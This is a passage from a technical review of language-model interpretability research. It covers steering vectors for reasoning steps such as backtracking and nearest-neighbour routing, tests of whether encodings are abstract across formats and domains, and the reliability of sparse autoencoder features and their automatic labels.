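Lippl and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with their own, but some were much vaguer. They named one cluster after the nearest-neighbour method, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. GPT-4o labelled the same cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which could describe almost any way of solving the problem. The injection experiments therefore test the researchers' labels more than the automatic ones.

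### How large are the effects?

The table shows how injecting each of six vectors changes Phi-4's behaviour. The "best setting" column gives the largest effect across six layers and several strengths. The next column subtracts the effect of adding the same vector at the end of the residual stream, where it can only make certain words more likely. The last column uses layer 17 and the same strength for every vector.

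| Vector | Behaviour measured | Best setting | After subtracting the word effect | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the method | +56.1% | +33.2% | +0.7% |
| Generate a path | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +73.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute distance | Position of the first distance sum | −86.5% | −44.8% | −85.9% |
| Final answer | Position of the final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −60.5% |
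| Compare or verify | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | −26.1% |

A negative change in position means the behaviour came earlier. The vectors for generating paths, computing distances and giving the final answer had substantial effects in every column. The effect of the nearest-neighbour vector almost disappeared at the fixed setting, but Lippl and colleagues found that this vector works better in a slightly earlier layer. The second verification vector reduced the number of verification words at the fixed setting.

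The largest percentage in the table is probably the least informative. At its best setting, the first "compare or verify" vector made comparison words about 12 times as common, but the model proposed 95.5% fewer different routes to compare. A vector that the researchers built to favour the same 100 words had an even larger effect (+2,458.5%).

The nearest-neighbour result is better evidence of an operation. The vector built from favoured words increased the share of nearest-neighbour routes by only 21.1%, compared with 56.1% for the original vector. The original vector also changed the total number of different routes by only 4.2% at its best setting. The model has to use the distances in the prompt to produce more nearest-neighbour routes, so extra words about nearness wouldn't be enough.

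### Adding and transferring operations

To test whether operations can be added, Lippl and colleagues used vectors from short example prompts instead of the clusters. One task was to name the last node of a path, and the other to name the node with the higher reward. The combined task gave two paths, such as B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, with rewards of 65 for A, 15 for V, and 75 or 45 for Y. The answer is A, because it has a higher reward than V, the other end node, and Y isn't on either path.

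Adding the two vectors let Llama 3 8B perform almost as well without examples as it did with them. The sum worked in only some of the other models tested, which included both versions of Phi-4 and several Qwen models. Since neither vector came from a cluster, the result doesn't show that the operations found in long solutions can be added in the same way.

The researchers then took four vectors from Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning's work on AIME questions and injected them into Phi-4 as it solved the travelling salesperson problem. The vectors were labelled "solve equation", "verification", "plan final answer" and "spatial reasoning". All four significantly increased both the number of different routes (reported effects of 0.97 to 1.29) and the share of nearest-neighbour routes (2.8% to 6.2%).

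Oddly, a vector for solving equations has much the same effect on routes as one for spatial reasoning. Both behaviours are typical of Phi-4-Reasoning, so the vectors may be pushing Phi-4 towards a general reasoning style instead of transferring four separate operations. Injecting a vector from a punctuation cluster would help test this.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of transfer. Lippl and colleagues used simple prompts to extract one vector for naming the first node of a path and another for naming the last. They then injected each vector into Phi-4 partway through a solution, just after it had written a route. The "first" vector made the model mention the route's first city more often, and the "last" vector did the same for the last city. Neither significantly increased mentions of the other city.

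### Backtracking

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, and they often abandon one approach and try another, which is called backtracking. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied this and other behaviours in three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 solutions by behaviour, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and adding outside knowledge. For each behaviour, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average for the labelled passages to get a vector. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made that behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made it rarer.

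The labelled passages include words such as "Wait", so a backtracking vector might only promote those words. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked. They built a second vector from the activations of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same text. Both vectors made the distilled version backtrack, and their cosine similarity was about 0.74. The base model's vector did not directly promote "wait" or "but".

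Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training linked a new behaviour to a direction the base model already had. They studied only one reasoning model, and their main measure was the frequency of words such as "wait". Random noise also raised the frequency of "Wait", but by much less.

The direction did not work as a probe for backtracking. It was present throughout the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or did not backtrack when it was present. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

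### Confidence and commitment

One possible signal is the model's confidence in its current answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84 to 89% of solutions, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they repeated it about five to nine times on average before stopping.

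After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The difference between the centroids for high and low ratings gave a *confidence direction*. The difference between the centroids for final and earlier proposals gave a *commitment direction*. The table shows the gap between the effects of adding and subtracting each one:

| Model | Probability of a backtracking word: confidence direction | Same: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Same: commitment direction |
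|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence and commitment directions were nearly orthogonal (average cosine similarity 0.028) but had similar effects on backtracking. Only the confidence direction had a large effect on stated confidence. This pattern would make sense if confidence influences the decision to stop, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. In Olmo, for example, the commitment direction directly favoured the token that ends the reasoning.

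The effects also lasted over longer stretches of text. When the researchers kept adding the confidence direction after an earlier proposal, the models went on to write 1,323 fewer tokens and make 4.18 fewer proposals on average, with little loss of accuracy. When they subtracted it, the models wrote 2,511 more tokens and made 4.75 more proposals.

In R1-Distill Qwen, an activation's position along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether the model was about to commit to its answer, although steering along that direction had a large effect. The position did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering doesn't show how much a model uses the direction without intervention. The near-perpendicular directions also mean that controlling backtracking with one direction doesn't show that it is the only direction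 that can control it.

### Directions from a question's own working

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the activations that gave the right answer when copied into a direct-answer run to build what they call *task-solving directions*. For each question, they averaged the successful activations from the model's own working to get *c*⁺ and the failed ones to get *c*⁻. The direction was

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻

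They turned the last activation of the direct-answer prompt to point along *d*, without changing its length, and then let the model answer. They did this once per question, on 25 tasks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step working | 69% | 77% |
| Direction from the question's own working | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the failed activations | 9% | 16% |
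| Average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The models wrote an average of 19 tokens with a question's own direction, compared with 197 and 245 for full working. The accuracies aren't directly comparable, though, because sorting the roughly 200 activations per question required knowing the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, such a direction may contain little more than the answer "true". A model trained to predict the direction from the prompt alone did no better than answering directly.

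Some results do suggest that the direction can start a calculation. On a GSM8K question about money, Llama answered 121 directly, but with the direction it added 21 and 50 and correctly got 71. It wrote an average of 39 tokens for GSM8K and 55 for multi-step arithmetic, but only three for true-or-false logic problems. To test how much of the effect comes from the answer itself, one could build directions from activations that led to a particular wrong answer. If these produced the wrong answer just as reliably, there would be little reason to call such directions task-solving.

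The name is also misleading because averaging the directions for a task didn't raise mean accuracy. Arithmetic was an exception, with the average direction raising Llama's accuracy from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic and from 9% to 32% on GSM8K. The direct prompt tells the model not to show its steps, so the shared part of these directions may just counteract that instruction.

### From a steered step to an algorithm

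If a vector reliably makes a model produce nearest-neighbour routes, later layers respond to it in a way that favours those routes. The model could still be using any of several algorithms. In the sample problem that Lippl and colleagues provide, the distances between six cities are:

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | City 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **City 0** | 44 | 45 | 45 | 42 | 37 |
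| **City 1** | | 36 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| **City 2** | | | 32 | 38 | 42 |
| **City 3** | | | | 46 | 31 |
| **City 4** | | | | | 26 |

Starting from City 0, the nearest-neighbour method goes to City 5, then 4, 1, 3, 2 and back to 0, a total of 195. This is also the shortest possible route, so a model that checked every route would give the same answer. The share of written routes that follow the nearest-neighbour method gives some further evidence of which method the model used, but a model can also consider routes without writing them down.

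Changing one distance would make the two algorithms produce different routes. If Cities 0 and 2 were 70 apart instead of 45, the nearest-neighbour method would make the same choices, and its route would be 220 long. An exhaustive search would find a route of 204, such as 0, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3, 0. If steering made the model choose the route of 220 more often, the effect would be harder to explain as an improvement in search.

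A patch could then test each step. After visiting Cities 0 and 5, a model using the nearest-neighbour method should go to City 4, which is 26 away. If a researcher replaced the model's encoding of its current location with one for City 3, without changing which cities it had visited, it should go to City 1 instead, which is 27 away. Injecting a "nearest neighbour" vector doesn't test a prediction about a particular city, so it can't show that the model chooses its next city by comparing distances from its current one.

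## Testing whether the encoding is abstract

An encoding is abstract to the extent that it stays the same when something irrelevant to the category changes, such as the wording, format, language or domain. A vector that makes a model subtract, for example, might work only on English word problems with numbers written in digits. Researchers call this property invariance, and it is always relative to a particular change. An encoding of tense could be the same in English and French but differ between questions and statements, so anyone who calls an encoding abstract should say which changes they tested.

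### Training in one condition and testing in another

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, with these averages for sentences about the past and the future:

| | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| **French** | (0, 3) | (0, 5) |

A single linear probe can separate past from future in both languages. If it computes *h*₁ + 0.4*h*₂ and labels scores above 1.6 as "future", the past points score 0 and 1.2 and the future points both score 2. Testing the probe on new sentences in the same two languages would confirm that it works.

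A probe trained only on English learns a different rule. The English points differ only in the first coordinate, so the probe labels a point "future" when *h*₁ is above 1. Both French points have *h*₁ = 0, so it labels both "past" and gets 50% right. A probe trained only on French scores 50% on English for the same reason. The step from past to future is (2, 0) in English and (0, 2) in French. The activations therefore distinguish the tenses along perpendicular directions in the two languages, which the probe trained on both languages didn't reveal.

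A score of 50% can also occur when the direction transfers between languages but the cut-off doesn't. If the French points were (3, 3) and (5, 3), the step would be (2, 0) in both languages, but the English rule would label both French points as future. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it would be 1 here but 0.5 for the perpendicular steps. Researchers should therefore report the AUC as well as the accuracy, or subtract each language's average activation before testing.

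### Hidden contexts in monkeys and language models

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call this measure *cross-condition generalization performance* and use it to define when a representation is abstract. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and rewards depended on a hidden context, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials.

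Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. For each division, the researchers trained linear probes on some conditions, tested them on the others, and averaged the results over all choices of training conditions. They compared these averages with those for randomly placed points. They also computed a *parallelism score*, based on the cosine between the steps in different conditions. This score would be 0 in the English–French example.

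Shortly after an image appeared, ordinary probes could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was at chance. In another area, just before neurons responded to the image, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition performance was about 80%, so only this second encoding was abstract.

The researchers also checked the method on a small network they had trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. For all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four, probes could distinguish the groups almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. As expected, only the two divisions that the network had learned to report had cross-condition performance significantly above chance.

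Cross-condition performance for context was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.065 to 0.107 depending on the brain area. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by 0.053 to 0.069. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results because the drop in ordinary accuracy was not significant, but those estimates were much noisier, so the data don't show that only abstraction declines when the monkeys make mistakes.

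Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the task. The models saw made-up words such as "baf", answered "left" or "right", and received feedback. Then, without warning, every correct answer reversed. A model that has worked out this structure can use one mistake to correct its answers for all the other words. In sessions where models did this, probes for the context scored 0.850 on words they had not been trained on, compared with 0.754 in other sessions. Ordinary probe accuracy also rose, from 0.788 to 0.862, so the context had become easier to decode overall, which accounts for much of the improvement.

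Training models to make the steps between conditions more parallel raised the share of sessions with this kind of inference from 16.2% to 43.2%, which is some evidence that the geometry helps. But the training needed labels for the context, response and outcome, so the models may have benefited from the labels instead. Repeating the training with scrambled context labels would distinguish between these explanations. Ordinary training on examples of the task raised the share to 76.1%.

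### Two reasons why a direction doesn't transfer

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of failed transfer. The probe may have relied on a leaked cue in the training data, such as sentence length, or the model may encode the category differently in each condition, as in the English–French example. Training the probe on several conditions helps with the first problem, because an accidental cue is less likely to hold in all of them, but it can't make two different encodings the same.

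Their method splits each condition's direction into a shared part and a perpendicular part specific to that condition. In the example, the split would be

English: (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1)

French: (0, 2) = (1, 1) + (−1, 1)

If the language is unknown, one can use the shared part (1, 1) alone. The method identified grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity more accurately than ordinary probes when the link between category and condition changed after training.

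*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe for correct answers failed to transfer between datasets. The probe was trained on TruthfulQA and had an AUC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, which means it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUC by 23 to 42 points in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, but by at most 5.2 points in GPT-2 models.

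### How representational similarity analysis scores a head

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is another way to look for abstraction. It summarises a representation by the distances between responses to different stimuli, then compares these with the distances that a hypothesis predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). For an attention head, the hypothesis might be that prompts showing the same relation produce similar outputs whatever their format.

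Take two imaginary heads and four prompts. Each prompt gives examples of antonyms or synonyms, as either open-ended or multiple-choice questions:

| Prompt | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended | (1, 0, 3) | (10, 0, 3) |
| Antonyms, multiple-choice | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 10, 3) |
| Synonyms, open-ended | (1, 0, −3) | (10, 0, −3) |
| Synonyms, multiple-choice | (0, 1, −3) | (0, 10, −3) |

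RSA first computes the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts. It then gives each pair a target of 1 if the prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't. The head's score is the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the targets, which compares their rank order:

| Pair of prompts | Target | Cosine, head A | Cosine, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format | 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
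| Different relation, same format | 0 | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| Different relation and format | 0 | −0.90 | −0.08 |
| **RSA score** | | **0.87** | **0** |

Yet both heads encode the relation identically. In both heads and both formats, the step from synonyms to antonyms is (0, 0, 6), so a probe trained on open-ended prompts would work perfectly on multiple-choice ones. Head B scores 0 because the format has a much larger effect on its output and so largely determines the cosines. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns more generally that RSA can mislead when some features affect a representation more strongly than others.

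A high RSA score therefore means that the relation accounts for much of the variation in a head's output. High cross-condition performance means that the relation has a consistent direction, even if the format has a larger effect. Both are reasonable meanings of "abstract", but different heads can score highly on each measure.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used RSA to test whether function vectors are abstract. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest causal effects on a task. They studied seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each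 combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own cluster when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer doesn't explain the split.

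The researchers then ranked the heads by RSA score and summed the outputs of the best ones to get what they call *concept vectors*. These vectors clustered mainly by relation but retained some information about the format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type.

Function vectors can be nearly orthogonal across formats and still encode a relation in a way that a linear method could read across them. For example, head B's outputs for antonyms in the two formats have a cosine of only 0.08, but the relation has the same direction in both. So near-orthogonality doesn't establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that function vectors have no such abstract encoding. A better test would subtract the average function vector for each format before comparing the vectors, or train a probe for the relation on one format and test it on another.

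The two methods mostly chose different heads:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The top few heads in each ranking hardly overlap, but longer lists of top heads share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance. Heads that matter for the task are therefore more likely than others to have a high RSA score.

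### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare how well the vectors steer, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts. One gave three examples of English antonyms, then two of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points:

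| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet". The function vector seems to have carried the language of its source prompts as well as the relation, and the multiple-choice version mainly carried the format. Function vectors from Spanish prompts also pushed the larger models towards French translations, so the vectors may encode something closer to "foreign language" than to "French".

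Antonyms are a favourable example, because the researchers used antonym prompts to tune the vectors' strength and the number of heads. Across all seven relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors more often kept a positive effect when the formats differed, though their effects were smaller.

In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from *English* antonym prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym. This is good evidence that the vectors represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym", and that the prompt determines the language of the answer.

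However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, while function vectors can introduce one.

### Are abstract heads only weakly causal?

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations differ from those that drive performance. Patching within a single format could favour heads tied to that format, so they patched head outputs from one format into another, in all six combinations. In every combination, the five heads with the largest effects included none of the top five concept heads. Patching a single head from multiple-choice into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, compared with 0.02 in the other direction. Some function-vector heads therefore carry information that works in more than one format, which makes it more likely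 that they encode something abstract.

Patching one head at a time can also miss a head whose function other heads duplicate. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads in growing groups from 17 models, which had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA with B. They ranked the heads again for this task. Removing the heads with the largest patching effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads, and removing concept heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more. Both lowered accuracy more than random removal in all 17 models, so the concept heads as a group do contribute to the task.

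That experiment also has limits. The loss from removing concept heads peaked when 19.5% of all heads had been removed, and a group that large probably includes many heads with strong patching effects. The random groups also weren't matched to the concept heads by layer. A cleaner test would remove only the concept heads that rank low on patching, and compare the loss with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

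Some of the gap between the two kinds of head comes from how researchers choose them, since heads selected for their effect on the answer will naturally have larger effects than heads selected for something else. The split resembles the one Sadeghi and Becker found between the best directions for probing and the best directions for steering, which held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. RSA adds another bias because it misses heads like head B.

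In these models, format appears to strongly shape the outputs of the heads with the largest effects, but the experiments don't establish that abstract encodings play only a small part in producing the answer. To test this, one could subtract each format's average output from the outputs of the function-vector heads and patch only the remainder from one format into another. If this restored the relation, it would show that these heads contain an abstract encoding that helps produce the answer, even though they seemed to lack one.

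Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possible roles for the concept heads. They may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, or they may be a backup that works independently. To help tell these roles apart, researchers could remove the concept heads and check whether the function-vector heads' outputs still distinguish the relations.

### Moving an operation from integers to letters

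A test can also change the domain instead of the format. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether an operation transfers between domains in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The domains were the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary numbers. The operations were moving one place forward, moving one place back, and reflecting, which swaps the first item with the last, the second with the second last, and so on.

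Shan calculated a separate vector for each input instead of one average for the operation. For the integer 3, the method works like this:

1. Record the activation when the prompt asks for the number before 3, and subtract the activation when it asks for the number after 3.
2. Move five places along to get the input in the other domain. This takes 3 to 8, which corresponds to the letter i.
3. Ask the model for the letter after i, and add the vector from step 1 to its activation.
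4. Check whether the model shifts from j, the letter after i, towards h, the letter before it.

The five-place shift helps rule out the possibility that the vector merely carries the answer "2". If the vector did, it should push the model towards c, the letter in the same position, and not towards h.

The controls for each vector were a vector for the wrong change of operation, 32 random vectors of the same length, and four patches that should change nothing. Shan measured *recovery*, which is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it had the full effect of changing the operation in the prompt.

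Two ways of wording the prompt, three pairs of domains and six changes of operation gave 36 candidates. Shan chose the layers using one set of data, called construction, and then tested the candidates on a separate set, called confirmation. Shan fixed the candidates, controls and criteria before seeing the confirmation data, though in private records rather than a public registry. A candidate was eligible only if the model was accurate enough on the unpatched tasks:

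| Stage | Candidates | Eligible | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| Confirmation | 36 | 6 | 3 |

Only one candidate passed both times: the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, with the more explicit wording. Its average recovery was 0.55. Random vectors accounted for little of this, but vectors for the wrong operation gave about 0.29, more than half as much, possibly because some of them also subtract the "next" operation, which would make j less likely without making h more likely. The advantage over the wrong operation was 0.37 from integers to letters but only 0.16 from letters to integers.

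Shan repeated the test of this candidate with different software and got the same estimates. This makes a programming error less likely, but it adds no evidence from new inputs or models.

### What the correction and the failures mean

With 36 candidates, some could pass by luck. If none had a real effect and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Shan used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 36, the next smallest by 35, and so on. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%. The successful candidate had a *p*-value of 0.0002, which became 0.007 after correction.

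The correction reduces the risk that one of many tests appears significant by chance, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. It doesn't fix a flaw that affects every test, such as a control that fails to rule out another explanation.

The data show that transfer is less rare than "one success in 36" suggests. In confirmation, 30 candidates were ineligible because the model couldn't do the tasks reliably enough for the test. Shan never measured their effects and gave them a *p*-value of 1, so they aren't evidence that the model's encodings were specific to one domain. Of the six candidates Shan did measure, three passed. One of these was the same change between integers and letters with the other wording, which had not passed in construction. Even the measured failures apply only to one position in the prompt and two of the 28 layers.

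Other models appear to share operations across domains. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. Patching activations between ordinary sums and questions about months had predictable effects. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a learned map for "add one" transferred between text and images and between addition and subtraction. The map's output was closest to the average activation for the correct next number in 65 to 70% of cases.

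## How far dimensions found without labels can be interpreted

Most of the methods so far search the activations for a category chosen in advance, such as a weekday or an operation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from the activations without labels, and a person or a language model then has to work out what each one represents. This can reveal encodings that nobody thought to look for, but the directions are also easy to mislabel.

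### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild the activations of another model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which has two steps:

1. **Encode.** Turn the activation *h* into a list of strengths, *z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
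2. **Decode.** Rebuild the activation as a sum of directions, *ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions *d*ⱼ to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions instead keep only the *k* largest strengths. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it contains many more directions than the activation has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

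Researchers call each learned dimension a latent or a feature, although "feature" also means the property of the text that the dimension is supposed to track. Each dimension has a readout, its row of *W*, and a displacement, its direction *d*ⱼ. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the displacement as the learned representation because Haufe warned against reading meaning into a classifier's weights.

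The loss does not reward a dimension for matching a human concept, so dimensions have to be named after they are learned. To name one by hand, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and looks for what they share. *DECODE* (2026) gives two examples: a dimension active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors.

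Few people can do this for 73,728 dimensions, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes the label. A second step scores the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving a language model the label and some passages with words marked, and asking it to pick out the passages where the marked words activate the dimension.

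### Splitting, merging and absorption

Suppose a small dictionary has one dimension for days of the week, and a larger one has seven, one for each day. We can describe this as one dimension splitting into seven or as seven merging into one. Both dictionaries may rebuild the activations equally well.

It isn't obvious whether any of the seven is "the same" as the original. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out an idealised case in which the original and its parts share one direction, but each part is active on different inputs. If the seven days contribute equally, each part's direction has a cosine of 1 with the original's, but its pattern of activity has a similarity of only √(1/7), or about 0.38. They also prove that two dimensions can point the same way and never be active together, or be perpendicular and always active together,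 so the common method of matching dimensions by the cosine between their directions can produce both false matches and missed ones.

Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose every weekday adds (1, 0) to the activation and Friday adds a further (0, 1), so the activation for Friday is (1, 1). An SAE with one dimension for each part reconstructs this activation with strengths of 1 and 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single dimension along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower when the Friday dimension also includes the weekday part and the weekday dimension is inactive on Fridays.

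Every passage that activates the weekday dimension still contains a weekday, so the label looks right. *DECODE* points out that this is why checking one dimension at a time misses absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a standard test for absorption that uses the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. Researchers train a linear probe for a letter, find the learned dimensions that detect it best, and count the cases those dimensions miss.

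*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty, which applies to each activation separately and so doesn't reward consistent choices across activations. Adding a term that rewards consistency significantly reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction.

Larger dictionaries also contain many dimensions that are rarely active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens. About 30% of dimensions in the 131,000-dimension dictionary were active 200 times or fewer, compared with around 10% in the 16,000-dimension one. According to earlier work that Suvorikova and colleagues cite, even SAEs of the same size learn different features when trained identically from different random starts.

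Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best found 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses, especially for a rare category.

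Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer the best defence of unstable dictionaries. If the months form a ring, an SAE can divide it at any points, and two SAEs that divide it at different points will differ in every dimension while describing the same ring. This probably explains some of the instability in real models, but it can't explain the instability in the artificial test, where every true feature was a straight direction.

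### Labels that fit the examples but not the dimension

A label can be too broad and still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score because it covers every passage that activates the feature, but it also wrongly predicts activity on "bus stop".

Writing new texts to fit a dimension's label exposes this kind of error. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two dimensions that such texts did not activate. One had been labelled as web development instructions but responded to the programming language Dart. The other had been labelled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

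A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which dataset supplies the examples, as in a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. Even a label that names the right concept can omit the range of texts in which the dimension responds to it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian, which has two alphabets, to separate script from language, wording and meaning. On average, 39% of the dimensions active on either of two versions of the same content were active on both, compared with a baseline of 13%. Many dimensions therefore carry over between versions, but an English label such as "mentions of Monday" does not show whether its dimension is one of them.

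Heap and colleagues tested whether a good score shows that a dimension reflects something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, most clearly with the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores fell close to chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

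A network with random weights gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a dimension for "Tuesday" and a language model can label it correctly, even though the network was never trained. However, Heap and colleagues found that dimensions in later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks were active on only one or a few. A label such as "deadlines", whose examples share no single word, is therefore better evidence of learning than a label for one word.

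Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. They report these scores:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores for automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with single dimensions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

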